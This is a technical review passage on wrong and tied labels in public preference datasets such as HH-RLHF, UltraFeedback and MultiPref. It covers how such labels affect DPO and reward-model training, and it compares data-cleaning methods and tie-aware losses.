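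It also holds for classes that are much closer together than the theorem requires. The embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B had an average length of 139.6 and clustered tightly within each class, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to their class average. If the separation figures use the same scale, the two class averages pointed in nearly the same direction, about 2 degrees apart for safety precautions and 8 degrees for acausal trades.

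Separation depends on the model as well as the data. Im and Li repeated the test for random flips with a smaller model and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned to follow instructions:

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades | Robustness to random flips on both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 | Lowest |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 | Middle |
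| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 | Highest |

On both datasets, models with greater separation were more robust, although beyond a certain separation the gains became marginal. Three models are too few to establish that separation is the cause. The smallest model may do worse for other reasons, and instruction tuning changes more than the distance between two averages. Raw distances are also hard to compare between models whose embeddings differ in scale and spread.

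Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and switching to a noise-resistant loss when it is low. This takes little compute because it only requires running the starting model on the data, but they tested it on an unusually simple task. All the statements in a persona dataset concern the same trait, so every label helps the model learn the same distinction. A general preference dataset combines many distinctions, and some of them appear in few pairs. At 30% noise, a preference that appears in 1,000 pairs still has the equivalent of 160 clean labels, while one that appears in 20 pairs has about three. The average distance for the whole dataset could therefore be large even if the rarer preferences were already lost.

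The replies in these tests were at most six tokens long, and Im and Li measured only preference accuracy, which would stay the same if noise halved every margin. They did not have the models write longer answers, so the results do not show how much the noise would affect the quality of generated text.

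## Wrong labels already present in widely used datasets

In the experiments so far, researchers set the noise rate themselves. To estimate it in a public preference dataset, they have a second judge label the same pairs and count how often the new labels differ from the originals. The second judge may be an expert, another annotator or a reward model, and the estimate depends heavily on which one is used.

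### Estimates for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback

Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF by picking the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between these crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers. If the researchers were always right, about 37% of the labels would be wrong. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 24.5% of the time. Both estimates fall within the 20 to 40% range that Gao and colleagues give for real datasets, but they assume that every pair has one right answer.

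Preference labels in widely used datasets are often unreliable. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes a re-annotation of human feedback data in which annotators could also judge both answers bad. The paper identifies six sources of unreliable labels, including plain mistakes, requests for book or travel recommendations, where the choice is a matter of taste, and pairs in which both replies were toxic. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes an attempt to find the ambiguous pairs in HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 relabel the data in four separate samplings.

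In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers from a pool of 17 language models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of only 59 to 68% for this dataset and finds that a separately trained reward model agrees with about 75% of its orderings. Cho and colleagues scored 8,000 pairs with another reward model, which contradicted 22.9% of the labels. Many answers are also too close for GPT-4 to separate. *TODO* (2024) counts identical scores in 17.0% of the 383,000 possible pairs and in 12.1% of a popular subset with one pair per prompt.

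### Why a reward model's disagreement is not proof of an error

A reward model and a label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, the reward model picks the better answer 85% of the time, and the errors are independent. The disagreement rate is then 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 22%, and about three in five disputed labels are correct. A reward model with about 77% accuracy would produce the 22.9% figure for UltraFeedback even if every label were right. Counting disagreements can also miss wrong labels. If the annotator and the reward model both favor long answers, they can agree on a wrong label.

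A reward model's confidence is also a poor guide to which labels are wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that when annotators agreed on a winner, a 27-billion-parameter reward model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.84. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the average was still 0.76. Labels on tied pairs are arbitrary, so the reward model will contradict about half of them, often with confidence.

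The two judges may also apply different standards. UltraFeedback's scores cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single chosen-or-rejected label forces a choice between them. A reward model that weighs those values differently will disagree with the label without either being wrong.

Disputed pairs are still worse training data on average. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, removing them before DPO improved models based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on almost all benchmarks. We can't tell from this gain how many of the removed labels were flipped, because the filter also removes ties and pairs with poor prompts.

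### How common ambiguity is in MultiPref

MultiPref makes disagreement easier to study because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Cho and colleagues divide them as follows:

| Group | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 42% |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 46% |
| Tie-majority | 1,274 | 12% |

Fewer than half the pairs have an undisputed label, and that count probably includes pairs on which some annotators chose a winner and others a tie. Figures in *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) imply that all four annotators gave the same verdict on only about 2,200 pairs, or 21%. *ResponseRank* (2025) finds that 26% of individual judgments are ties, after the removal of pairs with very long texts.

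Zhang and colleagues count 39% of MultiPref pairs as divergent, excluding those on which annotators had only slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement, allowing several reasons per pair. Length played a part in 38% of cases, a vague prompt in 20%, and factual errors or other defects in the answers in 14%. Most of these disagreements therefore came from differences in taste or interpretation, so it would be misleading to call the minority's labels flips.

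The choice of annotators affects the labels even when the annotators within each group agree. Jha examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. These are the easier pairs, because they exclude any that split either group, and the experts alone disagreed on 50.1% of the whole dataset. The groups disagreed about as often when the two answers came from models of very different overall quality as when the models were closely matched. This is only weak evidence that the groups also disagree on pairs with a clear winner, because a good model sometimes writes a bad answer.

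Jha also tested three language models as judges, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. An audit using such a judge would find more apparent errors in the experts' labels than in the crowdworkers'.

### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

Some wrong labels have an identifiable cause. GPT-4 rated each answer on separate qualities, wrote a critique of it, and gave it an overall score of up to 10. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes how developers turned the overall scores into pairs. They labeled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

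Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen answer and found that some top-scoring answers were bad. In the description of Argilla's model Notus, dvilasuero wrote that the critiques of these answers were highly negative, yet the overall score was usually 10. A false 10 makes a bad answer the chosen one unless another answer also scored 10. As a result, the chosen answer is often clearly worse than the rejected one, whereas ordinary annotator disagreement is mostly about close calls.

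Argilla first identified hundreds of cases and then about 2,000. If each affected a different prompt, that is about 3% of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts.

While the overall scores were being repaired, Argilla discarded them and chose answers by their average rating on the separate qualities. This changed the chosen answer for about half the prompts, far more than the error could have affected. Argilla then trained Notus, a model with 7 billion parameters, using the DPO recipe of an existing model, Zephyr. Argilla reports that Notus beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and on a collection of academic benchmarks, and matched it on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The improvement shows that the new way of choosing answers worked at least as well as the old one. It doesn't show how much harm the 2,000 false scores had done, because Notus wasn't trained on corrected scores.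 Argilla left open whether repaired overall scores would do better than average ratings.

### Training on the most suspicious pairs

Wang and colleagues tried to find wrong labels in HH-RLHF without an outside judge. They trained 10 reward models on the whole dataset, each with the data in a different order. A pair's "preference strength" was the average amount by which the 10 models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. Preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

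In an independent check on held-out pairs, GPT-4's labels matched the original labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Preference strength therefore helps predict another judge's label, especially at the extremes.

Wang and colleagues next split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each:

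| Position in the ranking | Accuracy on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Weakest 20% | Below chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Well above chance |

Training on only the strongest tenth of the pairs did not give the best result. Training loss on these pairs fell quickly to zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly less than certain, reduced the problem.

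Reversing the labels in the weakest 20% turned harmful data into useful data. This partly follows from the design, since reversing every label also roughly reverses the trained model's predictions. The ranking also selects any labels that go against the dataset's main pattern. If most crowdworkers preferred detailed answers and a minority consistently preferred short ones, the minority's labels would fall in the weakest 20%, and a model trained on them would also score below chance. The training results alone therefore don't suggest that the labels were errors, but the low agreement with GPT-4 suggests that many of them were.

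On the full dataset, Wang and colleagues compared flipping the labels of pairs with negative strength to smoothing them. With either method, accuracy varied less across the original held-out labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs where the two agreed. The uncorrected models did best on the original labels. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to noise, but random mistakes in the training labels cannot help a model predict random mistakes in the held-out labels. The uncorrected models more likely learned a consistent tendency of the crowdworkers that GPT-4 does not share.

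Wang and colleagues trained reward models, not DPO policies, and then used the reward models to tune a language model by reinforcement learning. With corrected labels, the language model drifted from its starting point at a steady pace, while without them the drift accelerated late in training. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers to harmful prompts much better than the baseline's, with a smaller improvement on helpful prompts. A variant that kept the original labels and only trained the reward model to give larger score differences on pairs with stronger preferences also improved the answers, so correcting labels does not explain the whole gain.

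### Thirteen ways to clean the data before DPO

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested data cleaning on DPO itself with the benchmark PrefCleanBench. The benchmark covers HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) and HelpSteer2 (a dataset of human judgments). It compares 13 cleaning methods. Ten of them come from five ways to flag pairs, each with one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that flips their labels. The other three are filters that only remove data.

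One flagging method uses GPT-4o to score both answers. Another averages the reward gaps from eight models trained on the dataset itself. Two more use a committee of six public reward models. One of these flags a pair when a majority of the models score the rejected answer higher, and the other flags it only when all six do. The fifth compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each of the two answers. Of the remaining three filters, one applies the fifth method's measure to chosen answers alone, and the other two select complex or diverse prompts.

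The main experiments used Llama3-8B with a beta of 0.1. A reward model outside the committee scored the trained models' answers, with higher values being better:

| How pairs were flagged | HH-RLHF: removed / flipped | UltraFeedback: removed / flipped | PKU-SafeRLHF: removed / flipped | HelpSteer2: removed / flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
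| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Committee, unanimous | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Committee, majority | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Help from the prompt | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing flagged pairs worked better than relabelling them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee's majority had flagged, they found many prompts that were bare greetings, vague questions or requests with missing information. Reversing the label doesn't fix a pair with a useless prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

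Removing the pairs disputed by a majority of the committee gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. GPT-4o judged the resulting models at least as good as models trained on uncleaned data for 65 to 77% of 200 prompts. These percentages exaggerate the benefit because ties count in favor of cleaning, so two identical models would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods reached at least 58% by this measure, but only two raised the average reward by more than 0.01. A second reward model scored every cleaned version of UltraFeedback slightly below the uncleaned one. The uncleaned dataset was Argilla's version of UltraFeedback, which already avoids the faulty overall scores.

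Majority removal again raised the average reward on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF with each of four other base models. The results on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 were mixed.

Better labels may not be the main reason for the gains. The filter for complex prompts doesn't use labels, and on HH-RLHF it kept about 6,000 prompts from 160,800 training pairs. It still had the best result in GPT-4o's comparison, 76%, and raised the average reward to 6.72. At a batch size of 64, it cut training from about 2,500 steps to fewer than 100. He and colleagues found that DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF peaks and then falls, so shorter training could account for part of the improvement. Removing pairs at random would have tested this, but none of the 13 methods does so.

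On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models disputed nearly halved the average reward. Majority voting removes those same pairs and others, yet it produced the best score. This difference is hard to explain by label quality. Yeh and Li note that without known correct labels, they cannot measure how many bad pairs a method misses or how many good ones it discards.

### What "0% noise" means in an injection experiment

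Gao and colleagues used a noise rate of 0% to mean full agreement with their scoring model. In many other experiments, researchers flip a share of the labels in a public dataset and call the original version 0% noise. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs they left unchanged may already contain errors.

If a share n of the labels is already wrong and the experimenter flips a share i at random, the total noise rate is

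total = n + i − 2 × n × i

The last term appears because flipping a wrong label repairs it. With 20% natural noise, one in five injected flips is a correction. By the earlier rule for the value of noisy labels, an experiment on 10,000 such pairs would look like this:

| Injected noise | Total noise | Clean labels the data are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 3,600 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,304 |
| 20% | 32% | 1,296 |
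| 30% | 38% | 576 |
| 40% | 44% | 144 |

Each increase in the injected error rate removes the same proportion of the remaining value as it would in a perfectly labelled dataset, but the experiment starts with much less. Quality can therefore start to decline at a lower injected rate, and the comparison with "0%" leaves out any harm the natural errors had already done.

Natural errors also tend to fall on closer pairs than random flips do. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, flipping a random 20% of their labels raises the share of wrong labels from 45% to 47% for pairs with a reward gap of 0.2, and from 5% to 23% for pairs with a gap of 3. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of adding errors on clear pairs, where the original data had few.

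Wrong labels already in a dataset also affect comparisons between training methods. A method that corrects labels during training may beat DPO at 0% added noise because it repairs these existing errors. Such a win doesn't show that the method would be harmless on data whose labels were all correct.

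## Adding tied pairs to the training data

Developers often discard pairs with similar answers before DPO, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models with and without these tied pairs, first with ordinary DPO and then with two modified losses that treat a tie as a possible outcome.

### Choosing the clear and tied pairs

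For translation, Chen and colleagues used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

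None of these labels contradicts BLEURT's scores, so the noise rate is zero by the standard that Gao and colleagues used. Any harm from the ties therefore did not come from deliberately flipped labels. But BLEURT is imprecise, and such a small difference in score is weak evidence about which translation is better. Another metric might well reverse many of the labels.

For summarization, they trained Pythia-2.8B on the human-labelled pairs of TL;DR, which have no quality scores. To find ties, they first ran DPO on the whole training set, then treated the pair with the smallest resulting margin for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data, and the rest were treated as clear pairs.

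To check this selection, they reversed the labels on all the summary ties and trained again. The win rate was 58.6% with the original labels and 60.9% with the reversed ones, a difference of 6 summaries out of 256. One would expect a difference this small if the pairs were ties.

### Quality against distance from the reference model

Adding ties changes how far training moves the model, so a comparison at a single beta could mislead. Chen and colleagues therefore trained at many values of beta and plotted quality against the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the reference model, averaged over the trained model's own answers. It is zero if the two models are identical. They measured translation quality with BLEURT and summary quality by the win rate against human-written summaries,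 with the reward model PairRM as the judge.

With ties in the data, quality was lower at nearly every distance, and the models usually stayed closer to the reference model. Some runs at the same beta:

| Task | Beta | KL without ties | KL with ties | Quality without ties | Quality with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.7 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| French–English | 1.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
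| TL;DR | 0.1 | 26.8 | 17.2 | 62.5% | 57.4% |
| TL;DR | 0.3 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 63.7% | 58.6% |

Adding ties reduced translation quality modestly. Excluding one run that produced repetitive translations, DPO raised the Chinese–English score from 61.6 to at most 67.1 without ties and 66.6 with them, so ties reduced the gain by about a tenth. On French, the best scores differed by 0.1. Ties had a larger effect on summaries, lowering the win rate by up to 7 points, with a drop at all six values of beta tested both with and without ties. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 3 points and comes from one training run, so the consistent drop is better evidence than any single difference.

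For Chinese, the comparison at equal KL from the reference model rests on fewer runs than the plots suggest. Every run without ties ended at a KL of at least 29, and only two runs with ties ended above 29. Those two scored about 0.4 and 0.5 points lower than runs without ties at similar KL. Adding ties also didn't always regularize the model, since at a beta of 0.5 the models trained with ties ended further from the reference model than those trained without them on both French and TL;DR.

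In one case, staying close to the starting model clearly helped. At a beta of 0.1 on Chinese, DPO without ties reached the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, by producing long, repetitive translations about three times the length of the human ones. Their score on COMET, another automatic metric, was well below the starting model's. With ties in the data, the translations at the same beta were only 16% longer than the human ones, and their COMET score was above the starting model's.

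### Why ties hold the model back

The target margin on a true tie is zero, so the formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues implies that an ideal model would keep the reference model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities. This constraint applies to half the pairs in the translation data.

This constraint emerges only from many ties whose labels point in no consistent direction, not from any single labelled tie. Suppose the model has a margin of 2 in favor of one answer. A label that agrees pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.12, and one that disagrees pushes it down with a weight of 0.88. When both labels are equally likely, the average push is downward, and the two pushes balance only at a margin of zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same implicit reward.

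Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out which features of the answers this affects. While margins are small, and if a feature is uncorrelated with the others, the weight that DPO adds to it is

added weight = (2 / beta) × (average difference between chosen and rejected) / (average squared difference)

Suppose the chosen answers tend to be longer, and half the data are ties with random labels that differ in length as much as the clear pairs do. The average difference in length halves, because the differences in the ties cancel, but the average squared difference stays the same, so the added weight on length halves. For a feature that is always the same in both tied answers, such as correctness, both averages halve and the weight doesn't change.

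Ties can therefore improve a model that would otherwise learn the wrong features. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, which summarizes the same research, describes a test in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels. In training, irrelevant details such as street numbers correlated almost perfectly with quality. When the test reversed that correlation, accuracy was 64% after ordinary DPO and 87% after DPO with added ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details. Accuracy stayed at 92% when the correlation held. The extra training data alone don't explain the gain, because adding ties that differed little in those details raised accuracy only to 77%. However, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that randomly labelled ties only reduce the effect of a stylistic difference in the clear pairs and don't remove it completely.

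The translation ties were less clear-cut, because two translations can have the same BLEURT score when one is more accurate and the other more fluent. Training on such a tie discourages the model from relying on either quality, which may partly explain why the ties lowered translation scores.

Chen and colleagues tracked the margins during Chinese–English training with beta set to 0.7. Without ties, the margins on clear pairs rose throughout, and the gradient weights levelled off after about 500 batches of four pairs. With ties, the margins on clear pairs rose much less, and those on ties hardly rose. The loss on ties increased, which offset the decrease in loss on clear pairs.

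A rising loss with an average margin near zero implies that the margins were spreading in both directions. Two ties with margins of 3 and −3 have an average margin of zero but an average loss of 1.55, more than twice the starting value. Their average gradient weight is still 0.5, as at the start of training. A clear pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of only 0.05, so ties can dominate the gradient late in training. In the experiment, the gradient weights stayed high when ties were present.

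The model trained without ties at a beta of 0.5 had an average margin of 0.6 on 3,980 held-out ties, with a standard deviation of 9.4. It assigned preference probabilities close to 0 or 1 to many pairs whose scores barely differed. Adding ties cut the standard deviation to 3.2 but also cut the average margin on held-out clear pairs from 9.5 to 2.3.

### Losses that include ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "neither is better". Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended it to include one, and Chen and colleagues derived a DPO loss from each extension. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also applies the Rao-Kupper model to preference data.

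Rao and Kupper assume that judges cannot perceive a difference below some threshold a. With m for the margin of answer A over answer B,

P(A wins) = sigmoid(m − a)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−m − a)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson instead keeps the Bradley-Terry rule that the ratio of the two win probabilities is e^m, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to their geometric mean:

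P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2v × e^(−m/2))

P(tie) = 2v × e^(−m/2) × P(A wins)

The constant v sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose a = log 3 (about 1.10) and v = 1, so that equally good answers tie half the time in both models. At v = 1, Davidson's model is equivalent to asking two independent Bradley-Terry judges, each using half the margin, and declaring a tie when they disagree.

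Each loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded outcome. For a clear pair, this is −log P(chosen wins), which falls as the margin grows. The label on a tied pair no longer marks one response as better, and the loss is −log P(tie), which is lowest at a margin of zero.

Suppose the margin is 2 in favor of A. The last two rows of the table give the push on the margin before multiplication by beta, where a positive number widens the margin:

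| | Ordinary DPO | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 88% | 71% | 53% |
| Tie | – | 25% | 39% |
| B wins | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| Push if A is the recorded winner | +0.12 | +0.29 | +0.27 |
| Push if the pair is a tie | +0.12 or −0.88, depending on the label | −0.67 | −0.23 |

The new losses narrow the margin on every tie, whereas ordinary DPO narrows it only when the label happens to contradict the model's ranking. The Rao-Kupper loss narrows it more strongly.

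### How far the new losses undo the damage

The next table shows the best score for each method, with the KL divergence in brackets. Where several runs shared the best score, it shows the one closest to the reference model. It leaves out the Chinese run with the repetitive translations.

| Training | Chinese–English | French–English | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
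| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO with ties | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper with ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson with ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

On Chinese, both new losses recovered the lost quality at less than half the KL distance from the reference model. On TL;DR, they did better than ordinary DPO at small KL distances. At a KL of about 10, Davidson's loss with ties had a win rate of 67.2%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary DPO on clear pairs only.

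For French, the new losses did worse than ordinary DPO on other metrics, although their scores in the table look equally good. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the human translation, reached 38.9 for DPO without ties and 39.1 with them, but only 36.1 in the best Rao-Kupper run and 37.8 in the best Davidson run. At a beta of 1.2, the Rao-Kupper translations were 57% longer than the human ones. The French ties had barely hurt ordinary DPO, so the new losses had little to improve, and they seem to have made the translations somewhat worse.

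The new losses also made it easier to tell ties from clear pairs. Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper probabilities to classify held-out Chinese–English pairs by their margins. At a beta of 0.1, this identified 33% of the ties for models trained using DPO without ties, 62% for DPO with ties, and 72% for the Rao-Kupper loss. Accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% for DPO without ties to about 72% for DPO with ties and 75% for the Rao-Kupper loss.

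In the version published a year later, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the new losses outperformed DPO on translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's conference slides, two translations counted as tied if different metrics ranked them differently, while each tied pair of mathematics answers was drawn at random from a question on which all eight sampled answers were correct.

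### Other possible explanations

Some of the quality lost by training on translation ties could come from weaker examples rather than from small score gaps. Every clear pair contained the best of 32 translations, whereas a tied pair contained the two with the closest scores, which were likely to lie near the middle of the range, where scores are densest. Training on ties therefore often meant raising the probability of a mediocre translation. Training on pairs of equally scored, excellent translations would help separate these causes.

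Adding the ties also doubled the translation data. More training would normally move a model further from its reference model, so the extra data can't easily explain why the Chinese–English models stayed closer. But the extra data complicates comparisons of quality at the same beta. Cho and colleagues later kept the dataset the same size by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with equal-score pairs.

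Chen and colleagues had no large dataset in which people had marked ties, and on TL;DR they identified ties by DPO's own margins. A small margin can also mean that a label is wrong and the model has failed to fit it, so removing these pairs may have removed some flips. The reversal test can't rule this out, because reversing a mixture of ties and flips could leave the win rate about the same or slightly higher. Discarding the labels of pairs with small but real gaps would also waste some information.

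The new losses' treatment of ties may not be the only reason for the recovery. Both losses also produce larger gradients than ordinary DPO on clear pairs that already have a positive margin, more than twice as large at a margin of 2. On clear pairs alone, the Rao-Kupper loss is the same as an existing variant of DPO that requires a fixed extra margin. The 2024 experiments did not include a run with either new loss on clear pairs only, so they can't show how much of the improvement depended on the ties.

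## Training with and without small-gap pairs

Exact ties are the extreme case of small score gaps, which are common. In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the two answers' scores differ by less than one point. Three studies give conflicting advice on what to do with hard pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) drops the pairs that a model finds hardest. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu et al., 2026) keeps pairs with small score gaps but trains on them with a different loss. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) trains only on the pairs with the smallest margins. All three report better results than DPO on the full dataset.

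### Three measures of difficulty

Gao, Li and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss. They randomly split a dataset in half, run DPO on each half, and compute each pair's DPO loss under the model that did not train on it. They average the losses over three such splits. A high loss means that the model did not learn from the other pairs to rank this one as labelled. On 300 UltraFeedback pairs, the ranking was similar across four models and closely matched the order in which the models learned the pairs.

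Pang and colleagues use the score gap, the difference between the ratings that the dataset's creators recorded for the two answers. This takes no extra computation. The gap is never negative, because the labels come from the same ratings.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed DPO margin of a Llama 3 model that has already gone through preference training, so the pairs on which that model most strongly contradicts the label come first. They then train a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the selected pairs.

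Validation loss rises as the margin falls and is 0.69 at a margin of zero. Gao, Li and colleagues therefore discard the low-margin pairs that Qi and colleagues keep, although the two groups compute margins with different models.

A pair can be hard because its label is wrong, because it is a tie, or because the model has not yet learned the skill that separates the answers. The three measures should treat these cases differently:

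| Kind of pair | Score gap | Validation loss | Selecting model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut flip caused by a scoring error | Wide | High | Negative |
| Tie | Near zero | Around 0.69 on average margins, but variable | Either sign |
| Correct label, skill not yet learned | Any size | 0.69 or higher | Positive if the selecting model has the skill |
| Correct label, skill already learned | Often wide | Low | Positive |

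The first row is the biggest problem for score gaps. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset labelled by a reward model. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's own margin favored the correct answer by 5.5. This mislabelled pair would count as easy if judged by its score gap.

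The measures pick different pairs in practice. Gao, Li and colleagues divided a dataset into easy, medium and difficult pairs by validation loss, and the score gaps in the three groups overlapped heavily, whether GPT-4 or a reward model gave the scores. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between outside score gaps and DPO margins on UltraFeedback, and some pairs with large positive margins had strongly negative outside gaps. Margins from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, however, correlated strongly with each other.

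### What dropping the hardest pairs gains

Gao, Li and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a cleaner Argilla collection of about 7,000 pairs. They compared DPO on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of the Argilla data) in random order. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

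Dropping the hardest pairs improved all four models on both datasets. The order of the remaining pairs made little difference. Hard pairs were more harmful on UltraFeedback, where they lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Gao, Li and colleagues link this greater harm to the dataset's known labelling errors.

In a second set of tests, they trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, ordered from easy to hard, and used language models as judges. AlpacaEval 2 reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

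| Test | Mistral, all pairs | Mistral, easiest half | Llama 3, all pairs | Llama 3, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The gains on the first three tests are large, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The filtered runs used half as many pairs, and the DPO scores on those tests came from an earlier paper. Pang and colleagues later reran the method with the published validation losses and a newer judge, with mixed results. On Llama 3, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. On the Argilla data, the raw rate fell from 12.2% to 5.2%. With a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions, the raw rate fell from 20.3%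 to 1.1%, though this drop may be due more to the training settings than to the choice of pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer answers.

Shorter training alone probably doesn't explain the original gains. When pairs were ordered from easy to hard, performance declined once training reached the hard ones. In a test on Mistral with the Argilla data, lowering the learning rate didn't postpone the decline, though it should have if the cause were simply too much training. Mixing random pairs into each batch, so that the model kept seeing easy ones, didn't help either.

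### Wrong labels or missing skills

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that hard pairs are mostly beyond the model's ability, not mislabelled. As evidence, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and found that performance still dropped. But this test can detect errors only if most of the hard labels are wrong. If 30% of them were wrong, reversing them all would raise the whole dataset's noise rate from 12% to 28%, assuming the easier pairs were labelled correctly. Reversing the labels of tied pairs would have no effect. The test therefore shows only that most of the hard labels were probably not flips.

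The most extreme pairs do look like flips. In the three easiest Argilla pairs for Mistral, the chosen answer is short and clear, and the rejected one is a rambling reply full of giggles and excited squeals. In some of the hardest pairs, the rambling answer is the chosen one. For example, one prompt asks the model to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does only that, while the chosen answer adds a long travel description. The model had learned from the other pairs to avoid such padding, so it confidently ranked the rejected answers higher.

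Further down the ranking, around the 60% mark where Mistral's performance began to decline, the examples have correct labels but require long addition or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Larger models could use more of these pairs. For Qwen 2.5, the best share of the Argilla data to keep rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 71% with 7 billion and 81% with 14 billion. If wrong labels were the only problem, the best share should stay about the same across model sizes.

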